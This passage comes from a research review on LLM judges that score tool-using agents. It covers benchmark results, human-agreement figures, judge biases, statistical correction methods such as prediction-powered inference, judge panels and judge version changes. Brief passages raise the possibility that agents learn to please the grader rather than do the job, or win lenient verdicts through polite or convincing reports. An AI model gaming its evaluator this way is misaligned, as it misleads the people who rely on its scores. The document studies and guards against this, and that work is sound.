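Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, tested more judges on far more cases, but asked a narrower question. They generated 3,808 business tasks, each with a reference sequence of two to five calls and a pool of about 13 tools. They wrote easy, medium and hard versions of each request, making the wording vaguer but keeping the same reference. Five agents, from a model with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, listed the calls they would make. No tools ran, so the judges saw only planned calls, without results. Six judges scored the plans with and without the reference, producing 321,648 paired evaluations.

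The judge gives four scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, for the choice of tools, the structure of their inputs, the order of the calls, and how much of the request the plan covers. A program scores the same four qualities by comparing the plan with the reference. For each score,

alignment = 1 − |judge's score − program's score|

and the benchmark reports the average as a percentage. If the program gives 1 and the judge gives 0.5, the alignment is 50%.

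Verma and colleagues expect a judge whose scores are unrelated to the plan to reach 50%. That is the right figure for random guessing when the program gives 0 or 1, but it is a weak baseline. A judge that gives full marks to everything has an alignment equal to the agent's own average score, which is much higher than 50% because the agents get most things right. The last column gives this baseline for the hard tasks, and the middle one gives the range of the six judges without a reference (the published averages may weight the tasks slightly differently):

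| Agent | Alignment of the six judges | Full marks for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3–84.6% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.1–81.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4–81.2% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9–79.0% | 74.4% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 69.0–73.3% | 65.5% |

Verma and colleagues describe the judges as converging to a band of 77% to 82%, regardless of size. The average falls in that band for three of the five agents, but the full range is 69% to 85%. The judges' scores are close together on any one agent, although the judges range from a 20-billion-parameter model to leading commercial models. Verma and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the task sets a ceiling that a more capable judge can't exceed.

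The last column suggests that the judges gave full marks to nearly everything, as their instructions told them to do "unless a clear structural violation exists". For Llama 3.3 70B, they did no better than automatic approval would have. The instruction is only part of the explanation, because a version of it with a default of 0.5 raised alignment by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest agents but by at most 1 point for the other three. With the strongest agents, the judges apparently either missed most of the errors or marked down about as much good work as bad.

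The judges also made many of the same mistakes. Averaging all six judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. Without a reference, they gave identical scores 92.6% of the time, compared with 79.1% with one, but much of that agreement came from their shared tendency to give full marks.

### Right and wrong references

Averaged over all tasks, showing the judge the reference raised the alignment of QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Most of the loss was in the score for order, where Gemini fell from 80.4% to 64.2%. Verma and colleagues attribute this to judges following the reference too closely and penalising valid plans that make their calls in a different order.

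This explanation is hard to reconcile with the scoring program, which also penalises reordering. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to know whether a purchase looks unusual. The reference checks the time of the purchase, then the amount, then combines the two results. The agent checked the amount first. Only the last of its three calls was in the same position as the reference's, so the program gave it a third of the marks for order. QwQ-32B gave it full marks, which seems right because neither check depends on the other, but the alignment score treats QwQ-32B's mark as a large error. A judge that penalised the swap would have been closer to the program's score.

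The published examples of Gemini's errors also suggest the opposite. In one, a user wants the growth rate of bacteria in cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life. The agent's plan has no step for calculating the shelf life. Gemini gave the plan full marks for order when it had the reference and half marks when it didn't. So the reference affects Gemini's verdicts on order, but the reason isn't clear.

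Verma and colleagues also tested the judges with a reference from a different task. On Llama 3.3 70B's plans for hard tasks, Gemini's alignment was 84.6% without a reference, 78.9% with the right one and 78.9% with the wrong one. QwQ-32B's stayed between 84.4% and 84.6% in all three conditions. They conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference, whatever it contains. But if Gemini had compared each plan with calls for an unrelated task, it should have rejected nearly all the plans, and its alignment would have fallen far below 78.9%. It seems more likely that the mere presence of a reference changes how Gemini scores.

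(The paper's main results also give higher figures for the right reference on these plans, at 82.2% for Gemini and 87.5% for QwQ-32B. By those figures, the wrong reference was worse than the right one for both judges.)

### The yardstick can be wrong too

Verma and colleagues checked their scoring program against human judgement on 120 hard tasks. A single annotator reviewed each task and agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores, but saw each score before deciding, which may have raised the figure. Agreement was lowest for the structure of inputs, at 82.5%, mainly because the program deducts marks for valid optional inputs that the reference doesn't use.

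Correcting the scores that the annotator rejected lowered every judge's alignment by between 2.8 and 10.2 points. It also changed which judge ranked first. QwQ-32B had the highest alignment with the program's scores, at 82.9%, but only 74.3% with the corrected scores, compared with 79.4% for GPT-OSS-120B.

The program checks the names of the inputs but not their values, so a plan to book a flight on the wrong date could get full marks. A judge with high alignment is therefore good at checking a plan's form, which is only part of judging whether the plan would work.

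Errors in code-based grading are common elsewhere too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five web and desktop benchmarks had recorded as failures. It found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, because the agent had succeeded (10.7%) or the task was broken (4.7%). In WebArena, for instance, the grader rejected a correct list of the single-book recommendations on a forum. The review didn't cover recorded successes, so it doesn't show how often code-based graders pass failed attempts.

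Some of a judge's disagreement with code may therefore come from errors in the code. But such errors can't explain most of the disagreement in Im's study. Even if 15.3% of the database check's 1,007 failures were wrong, and the judge correctly passed all of those, it would still have wrongly passed about 775 of the other 853.

### Studies with high agreement

Other judges have done much better. In *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), agents use a simulated iPhone to carry out requests with missing details, such as booking "my usual restaurant". People labelled 100 of the agents' paths. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the human labels on 95.7% of individual criteria (a kappa of 0.89) and 97% of whole-task verdicts.

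For *MM-ToolSandBox*, where agents act on information in images, three specialists separately labelled 100 paths. The default judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the majority label 86% of the time. Its kappa was 0.71, a little below the average of 0.78 between pairs of specialists. *AgencyBench* reports a kappa of 0.93 on 50 tasks.

LiveMCPBench gives two figures for how often its best judge agrees with people, 81.05% in one place and 78.95% in another. With 95 tasks, that is a difference between 77 and 75 paths, which is well within the sampling error.

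| Study | Sample | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues, whole tasks | 100 paths | 97% | 0.94 |
| AgencyBench | 50 tasks | – | 0.93 |
| *MM-ToolSandBox*, default judge | 100 paths | 86% | 0.71 |
| LiveMCPBench, best judge | 95 paths | 79% or 81% | about 0.4 (estimate) |
| Im, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | 120 conversations | 74% | 0.46 |
| Im, GPT-4.1 mini, original set-up | 120 conversations | 58% | 0.05 |

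The kappas for Im's judges follow from the published error rates. The kappa for LiveMCPBench is a rougher estimate. People compared their verdicts with the judge's on Claude Sonnet 4's paths, and the judge passed 79% of that model's paths. If people passed about as many, they would agree with the judge 67% of the time by chance, and the observed 81% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.43.

### Why the figures differ

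The most plausible reason for the spread is that the judges were told different things about the right outcome. Ning and colleagues' judge receives the user's profile, any hidden details of the task and a rubric with about five criteria, such as whether the agent booked the intended restaurant for the right time and number of people, so it mostly has to compare what happened with what should have happened. The judge in MM-ToolSandBox receives the conditions for success and a record of how the database changed. Im's judge has to work out for itself both what the agent should have done and whether the agent did it.

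Extra information doesn't always help, as the policy and the reference sequences show. A policy covers every customer, so the judge still has to find the rules that apply and check the facts they depend on. The judge has much less to work out when a criterion names the right restaurant.

The form of the rubric also matters, though less predictably. In one of Verma and colleagues' experiments, defining the four scores in detail instead of asking for a free assessment raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With a different judge and agent, alignment rose by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but fell by 0.8 on hard ones. Letting QwQ-32B reason before it answered never changed its alignment by more than 0.3 points.

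Agreement is lower on harder tasks, partly because agents make more mistakes on them. Without a reference, the judges' average alignment on Llama 3.3 70B's plans fell from about 95% on easy tasks to 84% on hard ones. The agent's score fell by about the same amount, from 96.1% to 84.5%. A judge that approved every plan would show the same decline, simply because more of the plans were wrong.

A poor judge can still agree with humans often if most cases have the same outcome. A second judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* checks whether the simulated user behaved sensibly. A human annotator decided that the user did in 90 of 100 cases. The judge agreed with the annotator 77% of the time, less than the 90% it would have reached by approving every case. Its kappa was 0.14, and it caught only 4 of the 10 failures.

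Small samples add uncertainty even when agreement is high. If about half of AgencyBench's 50 tasks were successes, a kappa of 0.93 means roughly two disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 13%.

These studies differ in their tasks, judges and instructions all at once, so nobody can say how much of the gap each factor explains. The choice of model alone clearly matters. In MM-ToolSandBox, four models judged the same 100 paths. People had passed 44% of them, while GPT-5.4 passed 28%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 34%, Gemini 3.0 Flash 46% and Qwen 3.5 397B 51%. GPT-5.4 failed 41% of the paths that people had passed, and the Qwen model passed 18% of the paths that people had failed. Changing the judge could therefore nearly double an agent's published success rate.

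### Verdicts on efficiency

High agreement on completion doesn't show that a judge can score efficiency. The human checks in AgentJudgeBench, MM-ToolSandBox and Im's study didn't cover efficiency, so they don't show whether a careful person would give a path the same efficiency rating as a judge does. AgentJudgeBench's tool-choice score does fall if the agent uses an unneeded tool, but not if it calls a needed tool five times.

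The closest evidence comes from agents that operate a computer through its screen. For Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, annotators went through agents' attempts at 305 long tasks, which had about nine subgoals each. For every step, they recorded which subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress on it and whether it completed it. The researchers then asked three sizes of GPT-5.6 to do the same. The table gives the results for the largest model, Sol, and the smallest, Luna, at their highest reasoning settings:

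| Question about each step | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it serve? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each possible answer, so a judge that always gave the more common answer to a yes-or-no question couldn't score above 50. Luna was therefore hardly better than such a judge at recognising whether a step had helped, though it was nearly as good as a person at recognising that an agent had finished something. The progress scores leave out steps where the judge was wrong about feasibility, so they may be too high.

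Wang and colleagues suggest that whether a step makes progress is partly a matter of opinion. If a step adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, a judge could defend either answer. But two people who labelled the steps separately agreed on progress with a kappa of 0.87, so ambiguity can't explain most of the gap.

These results probably mean a judge can detect the most obvious waste. Claude Opus 5 sometimes continued for more than 50 steps after completing every subgoal, and a judge that knows which subgoal each step serves should notice this. The judge is more likely to be wrong about a step that serves the right subgoal without advancing it, such as a search that returns nothing new. Progress also isn't quite the same as efficiency, since reading a spreadsheet back after writing to it may make no progress and still be worthwhile. Finally, clicks on a screen may be easier or harder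 to judge than tool calls.

Ning and colleagues studied a different kind of waste, asking the user for something the agent could have found out. Their measure, precision, is the share of an agent's requests that obtain new information that only the user has. Asking which restaurant is the usual one lowers precision, because past reservations contain the answer. The judge agreed with people on 93.9% of these decisions, with a kappa of 0.82.

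That is encouraging, but the decisions were relatively easy. The benchmark specifies in advance which details only the user can supply, so the judge only has to match each request to a list. Nobody has such a list for the searches an agent might need to find a fault in a large system. The sample may also have been small. In the main experiment, agents asked the user an average of only 0.08 to 0.35 questions per task, so 100 paths from that experiment would contain at most a few dozen questions.

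Im cites two other relevant studies. In AgentRewardBench, experts labeled 1,302 web-agent paths for success, side effects and repetitiveness (Lù et al., 2025). In a 2026 study by Mohammadi, judges found only 45% of the defects in paths that ended with a correct answer. If judges miss waste as often as they miss other defects, they will tend to overrate the efficiency of successful agents, which efficiency scores are mainly meant to compare.

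### Length, position and family

When grading chat answers, some LLM judges preferred the longer answer or the one they saw first. The preference for the first answer matters only in benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two tool-call paths. When a judge scores one path at a time, the order of the criteria may still affect the score, which is presumably why MCP-Bench shuffles its rubric.

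A judge's preference for length is harder to test on agents' paths than on chat answers, because long paths often come from hard tasks, on which agents fail more. A judge could favour length and still give long paths lower scores on average. A fair test would compare short and long paths with the same outcome. AgentJudgeBench is poorly suited to this because its reference sequences never exceed five calls. In Im's study, 57 of the 120 transcripts exceeded the judge's original input limit, but restoring the missing text changed its agreement with people by at most 2 points. Missing text therefore doesn't explain the judge's leniency, but this result doesn't show whether the judge prefers long paths.

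A more serious problem may be that judges pass failed attempts because the agent was polite. Im traced two retail attempts in which a faulty safety check rejected a legitimate request and the agent never made the required change. The database check failed both attempts, but the judge passed them. Two cases are too few to establish that courtesy influenced the verdicts. Rewriting the agent's messages bluntly while keeping its tool calls the same would test this.

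Judges may also favour their own family of models. GPT-5.4 was both an agent and a judge in AgentJudgeBench, and Verma and colleagues compared its scores with the program's on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall, GPT-5.4 overrated its own plans by 0.012, which is within its range for the other four agents (−0.024 to 0.034). But it overrated the order of its own calls by 0.172, compared with at most 0.008 for any other agent.

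That could be favouritism, or GPT-5.4 may often choose a valid order that the program marks down. In the second case, an unrelated judge would overrate its plans too. The published control, GPT-OSS-120B, treated GPT-5.4's plans much like other models' plans, but the comparison covers only the overall score. The unrelated judges' scores for the ordering of GPT-5.4's plans would help decide between the two explanations.

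In *MM-ToolSandBox*, judges from the Claude, Gemini and Qwen families scored every path and produced nearly the same ranking of agents, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. The researchers found no sign that the Claude judge favoured Claude agents. The Qwen judge gave four smaller Qwen agents success rates 7 to 12 points higher than the Claude judge did, but it was also much more lenient on the sample that people labelled, so the gap isn't evidence of favouritism. Even when rankings correlate strongly, a judge could still be biased by a few points, which may be enough to decide first place.

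OpenAI made all the agents and judges in Im's study, so the study can't rule out that some of the judge's leniency is a preference for models from its own family. Grading the same 120 conversations with another developer's model would test this directly, and Im has released the transcripts and human labels needed to do so.

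## How can a benchmark limit and correct its judge's errors?

A judge's errors can reverse a ranking if they favour one agent. Suppose agent A succeeds on 50% of tasks and agent B on 45%. The judge passes 95% of real successes for both, but it wrongly passes 10% of A's failures and 30% of B's, perhaps because B writes more convincing reports.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 50% | 45% |
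| Successes that the judge passes | 0.95 × 50% = 47.5% | 0.95 × 45% = 42.8% |
| Failures that the judge passes | 0.10 × 50% = 5% | 0.30 × 55% = 16.5% |
| Observed success rate | 52.5% | 59.3% |

B now leads by almost 7 points. Adding tasks would only make these wrong figures more precise. If the judge had made errors at the same rates on both agents, the agents would have stayed in the right order, although the gap between them would have shrunk.

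### The correction formula

A tester can undo this distortion after measuring two properties of the judge on attempts that people have labelled. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. Then

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 60% of an agent's attempts. The estimate of the agent's true success rate is (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.75, or 53.3%. This judge would pass 20% of attempts if all had failed and 95% if all had succeeded, and 60% is 53.3% of the way from 20% to 95%.

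The same judge overrates every agent whose true rate is below 80% and underrates every agent above it. Most agents on current tool-use benchmarks are below 80%, so a judge like this would overrate them.

The formula becomes unreliable when the judge is poor, because its denominator approaches zero. In Im's study of customer-service conversations, GPT-4.1 mini had a sensitivity of 0.985 and a specificity of 0.077, taking the database check as the truth. These values make the denominator about 0.06, so the formula would multiply any error in the observed rate by about 16.

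### Error rates differ between agents

The judge's error rates can differ between agents, so they should be measured separately for each one. In the example above, the formula recovers the true rates of 50% for A and 45% for B when it uses each agent's own error rates. Because human labels are expensive, a tester might instead measure the error rates once and use them for every agent. If that gave a specificity of 0.80, midway between the real figures, the formula would give A 43.3% and B 52.3%. B's false lead would grow from 6.8 points to 9, because the formula divides the gap by 0.75 without removing the bias that caused it.

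Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with exam questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a set called MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged their answers without doing it well for either. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was really 4.8 points better:

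| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made a wrong answer much worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. Using separate rates avoided this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference, explained below, was the only method that put Gemma ahead, but it overestimated Gemma's lead threefold.

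Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each agent, along with the difference between agents and its uncertainty. A clear difference is a good reason not to use the same error rates for all agents, but failing to find one isn't enough to justify doing so. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet the formula with shared rates put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points, depending on the judge, behind a model it was practically tied with.

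These were exam answers, not tool-call paths. Agents probably differ in more ways that could make a judge's error rate vary from one to another, including path length, how they describe their work and the kinds of mistakes they make.

### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

The error rates come from a limited sample, so they have their own uncertainty. Lee and colleagues include it by estimating the variance of the corrected rate as

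[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n judged attempts and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity s₀ is estimated from m₀ labelled failures, and the sensitivity s₁ from m₁ labelled successes. The first term is the sampling error from having few tasks, and the other two come from having few labels.

With so much uncertainty, a tester can often do better by ignoring the judge and using the human labels alone, as Lee and colleagues show. If the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, the formula can beat human labels alone only when that accuracy is above about 85%, even with an unlimited supply of judged attempts. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chat answers was good enough.

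Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more economically. It starts from the people's pass rate on a random sample of the agent's attempts, then adjusts for whether that sample was unusually easy or hard:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all attempts − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose human graders pass 52% of the sample, while the judge passes 56% of the sample and 60% of all attempts. By the judge's standards, the sample was slightly harder than the rest, so the estimate should be above 52%. With λ at 0.75, the estimate is 55%. A version called PPI++ chooses λ from the data, so that a poor judge gets a weight near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

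The table applies each method to the earlier case, in which the judge passes 60% of attempts and the true rate is 53.3%. It assumes 500 judged attempts and 200 human labels. The margins for the correction formula leave out its small-sample adjustments.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60.0% | 4.3 |
| Correction formula, with 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures | 53.3% | 8.1 |
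| Human labels alone | 53.3% | 6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 53.3% | 5.6 |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest margin, but it is the only method whose interval would typically miss the true value. Prediction-powered inference seems the best default for a benchmark. Even with unlimited judged attempts, the same 200 labels would leave it with a margin of about 4.5 points, compared with about 5.7 for the correction formula.

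The formula's one advantage over prediction-powered inference is that it still works when the labelled attempts have a different success rate from the new ones, provided that the judge's error rates haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs fresh labels whenever an agent is replaced. But a new agent may well change the judge's error rates too, and then both methods need fresh labels.

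### How many labels, and which ones

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) adapts nine common statistical tests to prediction-powered inference and checks them in simulations. It recommends that people label a random sample of at least 30 attempts per agent, with 15 as the absolute minimum. If the agents attempted the same tasks, people should label the same tasks for each agent. Anyone adjusting the judge's prompt should use other attempts, because a judge tuned on the labelled sample will look more accurate than it is.

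How much the judge adds depends on how well its scores track the human ones. If people label m of N attempts, and r is the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs, the labels are worth about

m / (1 − r² × (1 − m/N))

With 50 labels, 750 attempts and an r² of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of 30 labels, for an effective total of 80. With 105 attempts, it adds only 13. Arawjo suggests aiming for an r² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 for pass/fail verdicts. If r² is below 0.2, or kappa is below about 0.43, the judge isn't worth using. The default judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* has a kappa of 0.71, comfortably above the target, while the rough estimate of 0.43 for LiveMCPBench's best judge is right at the lower limit.

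Thirty labels are enough for the statistics to be valid, but usually too few to distinguish two agents with similar success rates. Even 80 effective labels leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on an agent's success rate.

Testers can have people settle the attempts on which several judges disagree, but shouldn't use those labels to estimate the judge's error rates. That estimate relies on a random sample, and disputed attempts are unusual, so the judge's errors on them are a poor guide to its errors elsewhere. More flexible methods are starting to appear. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lets testers use the preferences they have already collected to choose which pair of models to compare next, so they could concentrate on close pairs.

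A judge that agrees closely with people still needs correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 made few errors, but they favoured one of two equally good conditions. As a result, a standard test found a difference between the conditions about 37% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%.

Arawjo concludes that researchers should never rely on statistics from raw judge scores. This seems too strict for agents that are 40 points apart, if the judge is reasonably accurate on both. In the example that opened this section, a 20-point difference in false passes moved the observed gap by only 11 points. Correction matters most near the top of a leaderboard, where the gaps are often smaller than 11 points.

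### Graded efficiency scores

For a graded score, the equivalent of sensitivity and specificity is a table showing, for each grade a path can deserve, how often the judge gives each possible grade. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items with six possible grades and a judge that favoured the middle ones. The judge gave the higher of the two middle grades, "weak accept", to 312 items when 250 deserved it. Using 200 labelled items to correct for the judge's errors lowered the estimate to 265.

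That table has 30 independent rates. A table for MCP-Bench's 1-to-10 scale would have 90, and few benchmark builders could collect enough labels to estimate them all. A builder could instead merge the ten grades into three or four, or correct only the average.

Prediction-powered inference directly corrects the judge's average score using a sample that people have also graded. Suppose the judge's mean efficiency score is 0.72 over all paths and 0.70 on the sample, where people's mean score is 0.60. With full weight on the judge's scores (λ = 1), the corrected mean is 0.60 + (0.72 − 0.70) = 0.62.

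Arawjo gives an example in which correcting the judge's scores changes the conclusion. A student adds rules for plainer writing to an AI system that gives feedback on practice interviews. The new rules make the feedback shorter, and the judge scores long answers higher. On 60 sessions, the judge's raw scores show no real difference, with the new version 0.08 points worse out of 25. After correction with 15 labelled sessions per version, the new version is 1.43 points better. The judge's agreement with the human labels had looked excellent, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The data are synthetic, and Arawjo set the judge's bias to cancel almost all of a true gain of 1.5 points, so the example shows only that such a reversal can happen. A judge that scored long paths higher could hide a gain in efficiency in the same way.

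The pass/fail formula also applies when the judge labels each call as useful or not, with calls in place of attempts. If the judge labels 60% of an agent's calls useful, with the same error rates as before, the corrected share is again 53.3%. But calls in the same path tend to share errors, so a sample should consist of whole paths. For the same reason, 200 calls from 10 paths provide much less information than 200 calls from 200 paths.

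All of this requires reviewers who can agree on what efficient work looks like. If two careful reviewers give the same path very different scores, it is unclear what score the judge should have given.

### Shuffling the rubric and averaging

Correction removes a judge's bias from the average score but does not change its verdicts on single paths. Several other remedies are meant to improve those verdicts.

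MCP-Bench has its judge score each path five times, with the rubric in a different order each time, and averages the scores. Wang and colleagues tested this method by having three OpenAI models judge 50 tasks that used a web search server and a time server. With this method, the standard deviation of the three judges' completion scores fell from 16.8% of the mean to 15.1%. Three annotators rated their agreement with the scores from 0 to 2, and the average rating rose from 1.24 to 1.43.

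These are modest gains for five times as many judge calls. About nine-tenths of the variation between judges remained, as we would expect if most of it comes from lasting differences between the models. Averaging can cancel random variation, including from rubric order, but a judge that accepts every claim that a file exists will probably do so all five times. The test also varied shuffling and averaging together, so it can't show whether shuffling helped.

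Changing the judge's instructions may not correct its errors. Verma and colleagues found that detailed rubrics didn't always help and that having the judge reason before giving its verdict added almost nothing.

### Panels of judges

A panel should do better than a single judge if its members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The task was to decide how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other, and 100 people had labelled every item. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

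effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this is 9 / 4.13, or 2.2. However many similar judges joined, the figure could never exceed 1/0.391, or 2.6.

On the main dataset, the nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time, so a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it appears.

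The comparison is a little unfair to panels, because a tester can't identify the best judge without human labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on the main dataset, so the panel was clearly better than a judge picked at random. A panel makes sense when no labels exist, but once a benchmark has them, using them to choose one good judge and correct its scores is probably better value than paying for eight more.

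Judging how sentences relate is very different from judging tool-call paths, and judges might make more varied mistakes on long records. But the limited evidence on tool calls also suggests that combining judges may not help, since averaging six judges did no better than using the best one in Verma and colleagues' study.

### The cost of judging

Judging 20 agents on 104 tasks, five times each, takes 10,400 model calls, and each call includes the task, a record of the agent's path and the list of tools. Some benchmarks use a separate call for every criterion, which adds the cost of processing the same material for each one.

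In *Evaluate More, Spend Less*, Elshafey, Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues tested the effect of having a judge score several criteria in one call. The October 2026 test used Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building and evaluating AI applications. One combined judge scored six aspects of an agent's output, such as whether the agent completed the task, and another scored five aspects of tool use, such as whether the inputs were correct. On samples of 100 conversations, combining the criteria cut input tokens by 61% to 71% and running time by 36% to 46%.

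Scoring criteria together could let one verdict influence the next, although the prompt tells the judge to assess each one independently. Elshafey and colleagues report that the strongest judge models' scoring quality remained stable on several important criteria under combined scoring. They recommend combined scoring by default and separate calls for criteria that prove sensitive. Their eleven criteria did not include efficiency. MCP-Bench scores efficiency and completion in the same call, and its scores for the two are highly correlated. Before scoring the two together, a benchmark's designers should compare the results with those from separate calls.

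Human labels will often be the largest expense. Labeling 30 paths for each of 20 agents means reading 600 paths, some with dozens of tool calls. The money saved on tokens by combining criteria could help pay for these labels, which would probably improve the results more than repeating the judge's calls.

### When the judge changes

A continuous benchmark eventually has to replace its judge, because developers withdraw old models and benchmark builders want better ones. When the judge changes, the agents' scores can change even if the agents haven't.

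Changing a judge's version can drastically change its results. When *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a system that scored proposals, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The new judge gave 93% of all proposals the same score, so it could hardly rank them.

Updating a judge model doesn't move its scores in a predictable direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of old and new models as essay graders, and severity changed in all five. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose by about 0.04 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell by about 0.11 from 4.5 to 4.6. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no reliable gain between neighbouring releases of MiniMax's models. Among the Qwen3 sizes it tested, the only reliable gain was from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. A benchmark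 builder therefore can't assume that a newer judge is better, or apply a standard adjustment for the change.

The simplest protection is to pin the judge by fixing its exact model version, prompt and settings for the life of a release. The prompt matters as much as the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated an unannounced change of judge by keeping the same model and telling it to choose the lower score when in doubt. Pinning is most secure with an open model whose files the builder stores, because a company that hosts a model can withdraw it or change it without changing its name.

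When the judge has to change, the builder can rescore old paths with the new one. Suppose the best agent in spring scored 60% with the old judge, and the best agent in autumn scores 66% with the new one. If the new judge gives the spring agent's stored paths 64%, only 2 of the 6 points reflect a better agent, provided the tasks are the same. Rescoring requires the builder to keep complete paths, including tool results and any files the agent produced. If the judge inspects the environment, the builder also needs to keep a copy of the environment's final state.

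Rescoring puts old and new agents on the same scale, but it can't show whether the new judge is more accurate. For that, the builder needs a fixed set of paths that people have labelled. Suppose the earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, is replaced by one with 0.93 and 0.90. An agent with a true rate of 53.3% would see its score fall from 60% to 54.3% without any change in the agent itself. The labelled set would show that the new judge passes fewer failed paths and that its score is closer to the true rate. The corrected score is 53.3% with either judge.

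A fixed set of labelled paths gradually becomes less useful because it contains old agents' mistakes. The builder should keep it for comparing judges and add a random sample of labelled paths from each new agent. Judges that builders train themselves also need new examples. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that retraining a judge on newer models' answers made it much better at judging those models, with little loss on older ones. A retrained judge could be as accurate as before and still give different scores, so the old paths need rescoring.

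### Keeping checks outside the judge

Agents may learn to please a grader instead of doing the job. Reading their logs and keeping programmatic checks can help reveal this.

Such checks are useful even when no agent is trying to please anyone. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, compared four ways of having a model write instructions for an agent. An LLM judge scored how well the agent's paths matched a successful one, while code checked whether the agent had solved the task:

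| Source of the instructions | Judge's path score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 70.2 | 10.2% |
| Written in one pass | 76.7 | 30.3% |
| Revised by the model itself | 74.4 | 26.5% |
| Revised with a teacher's help | 75.5 | 34.0% |
| Written in a structured process | 76.8 | 16.7% |
| Written by people | 84.5 | 74.5% |

The judge correctly scored human-written instructions highest and having no instructions lowest. But it gave nearly the same score to all four sets of model-written instructions, although the best set led to twice as many solved tasks as the worst. A ranking by path score alone would have put the least successful of the four first.
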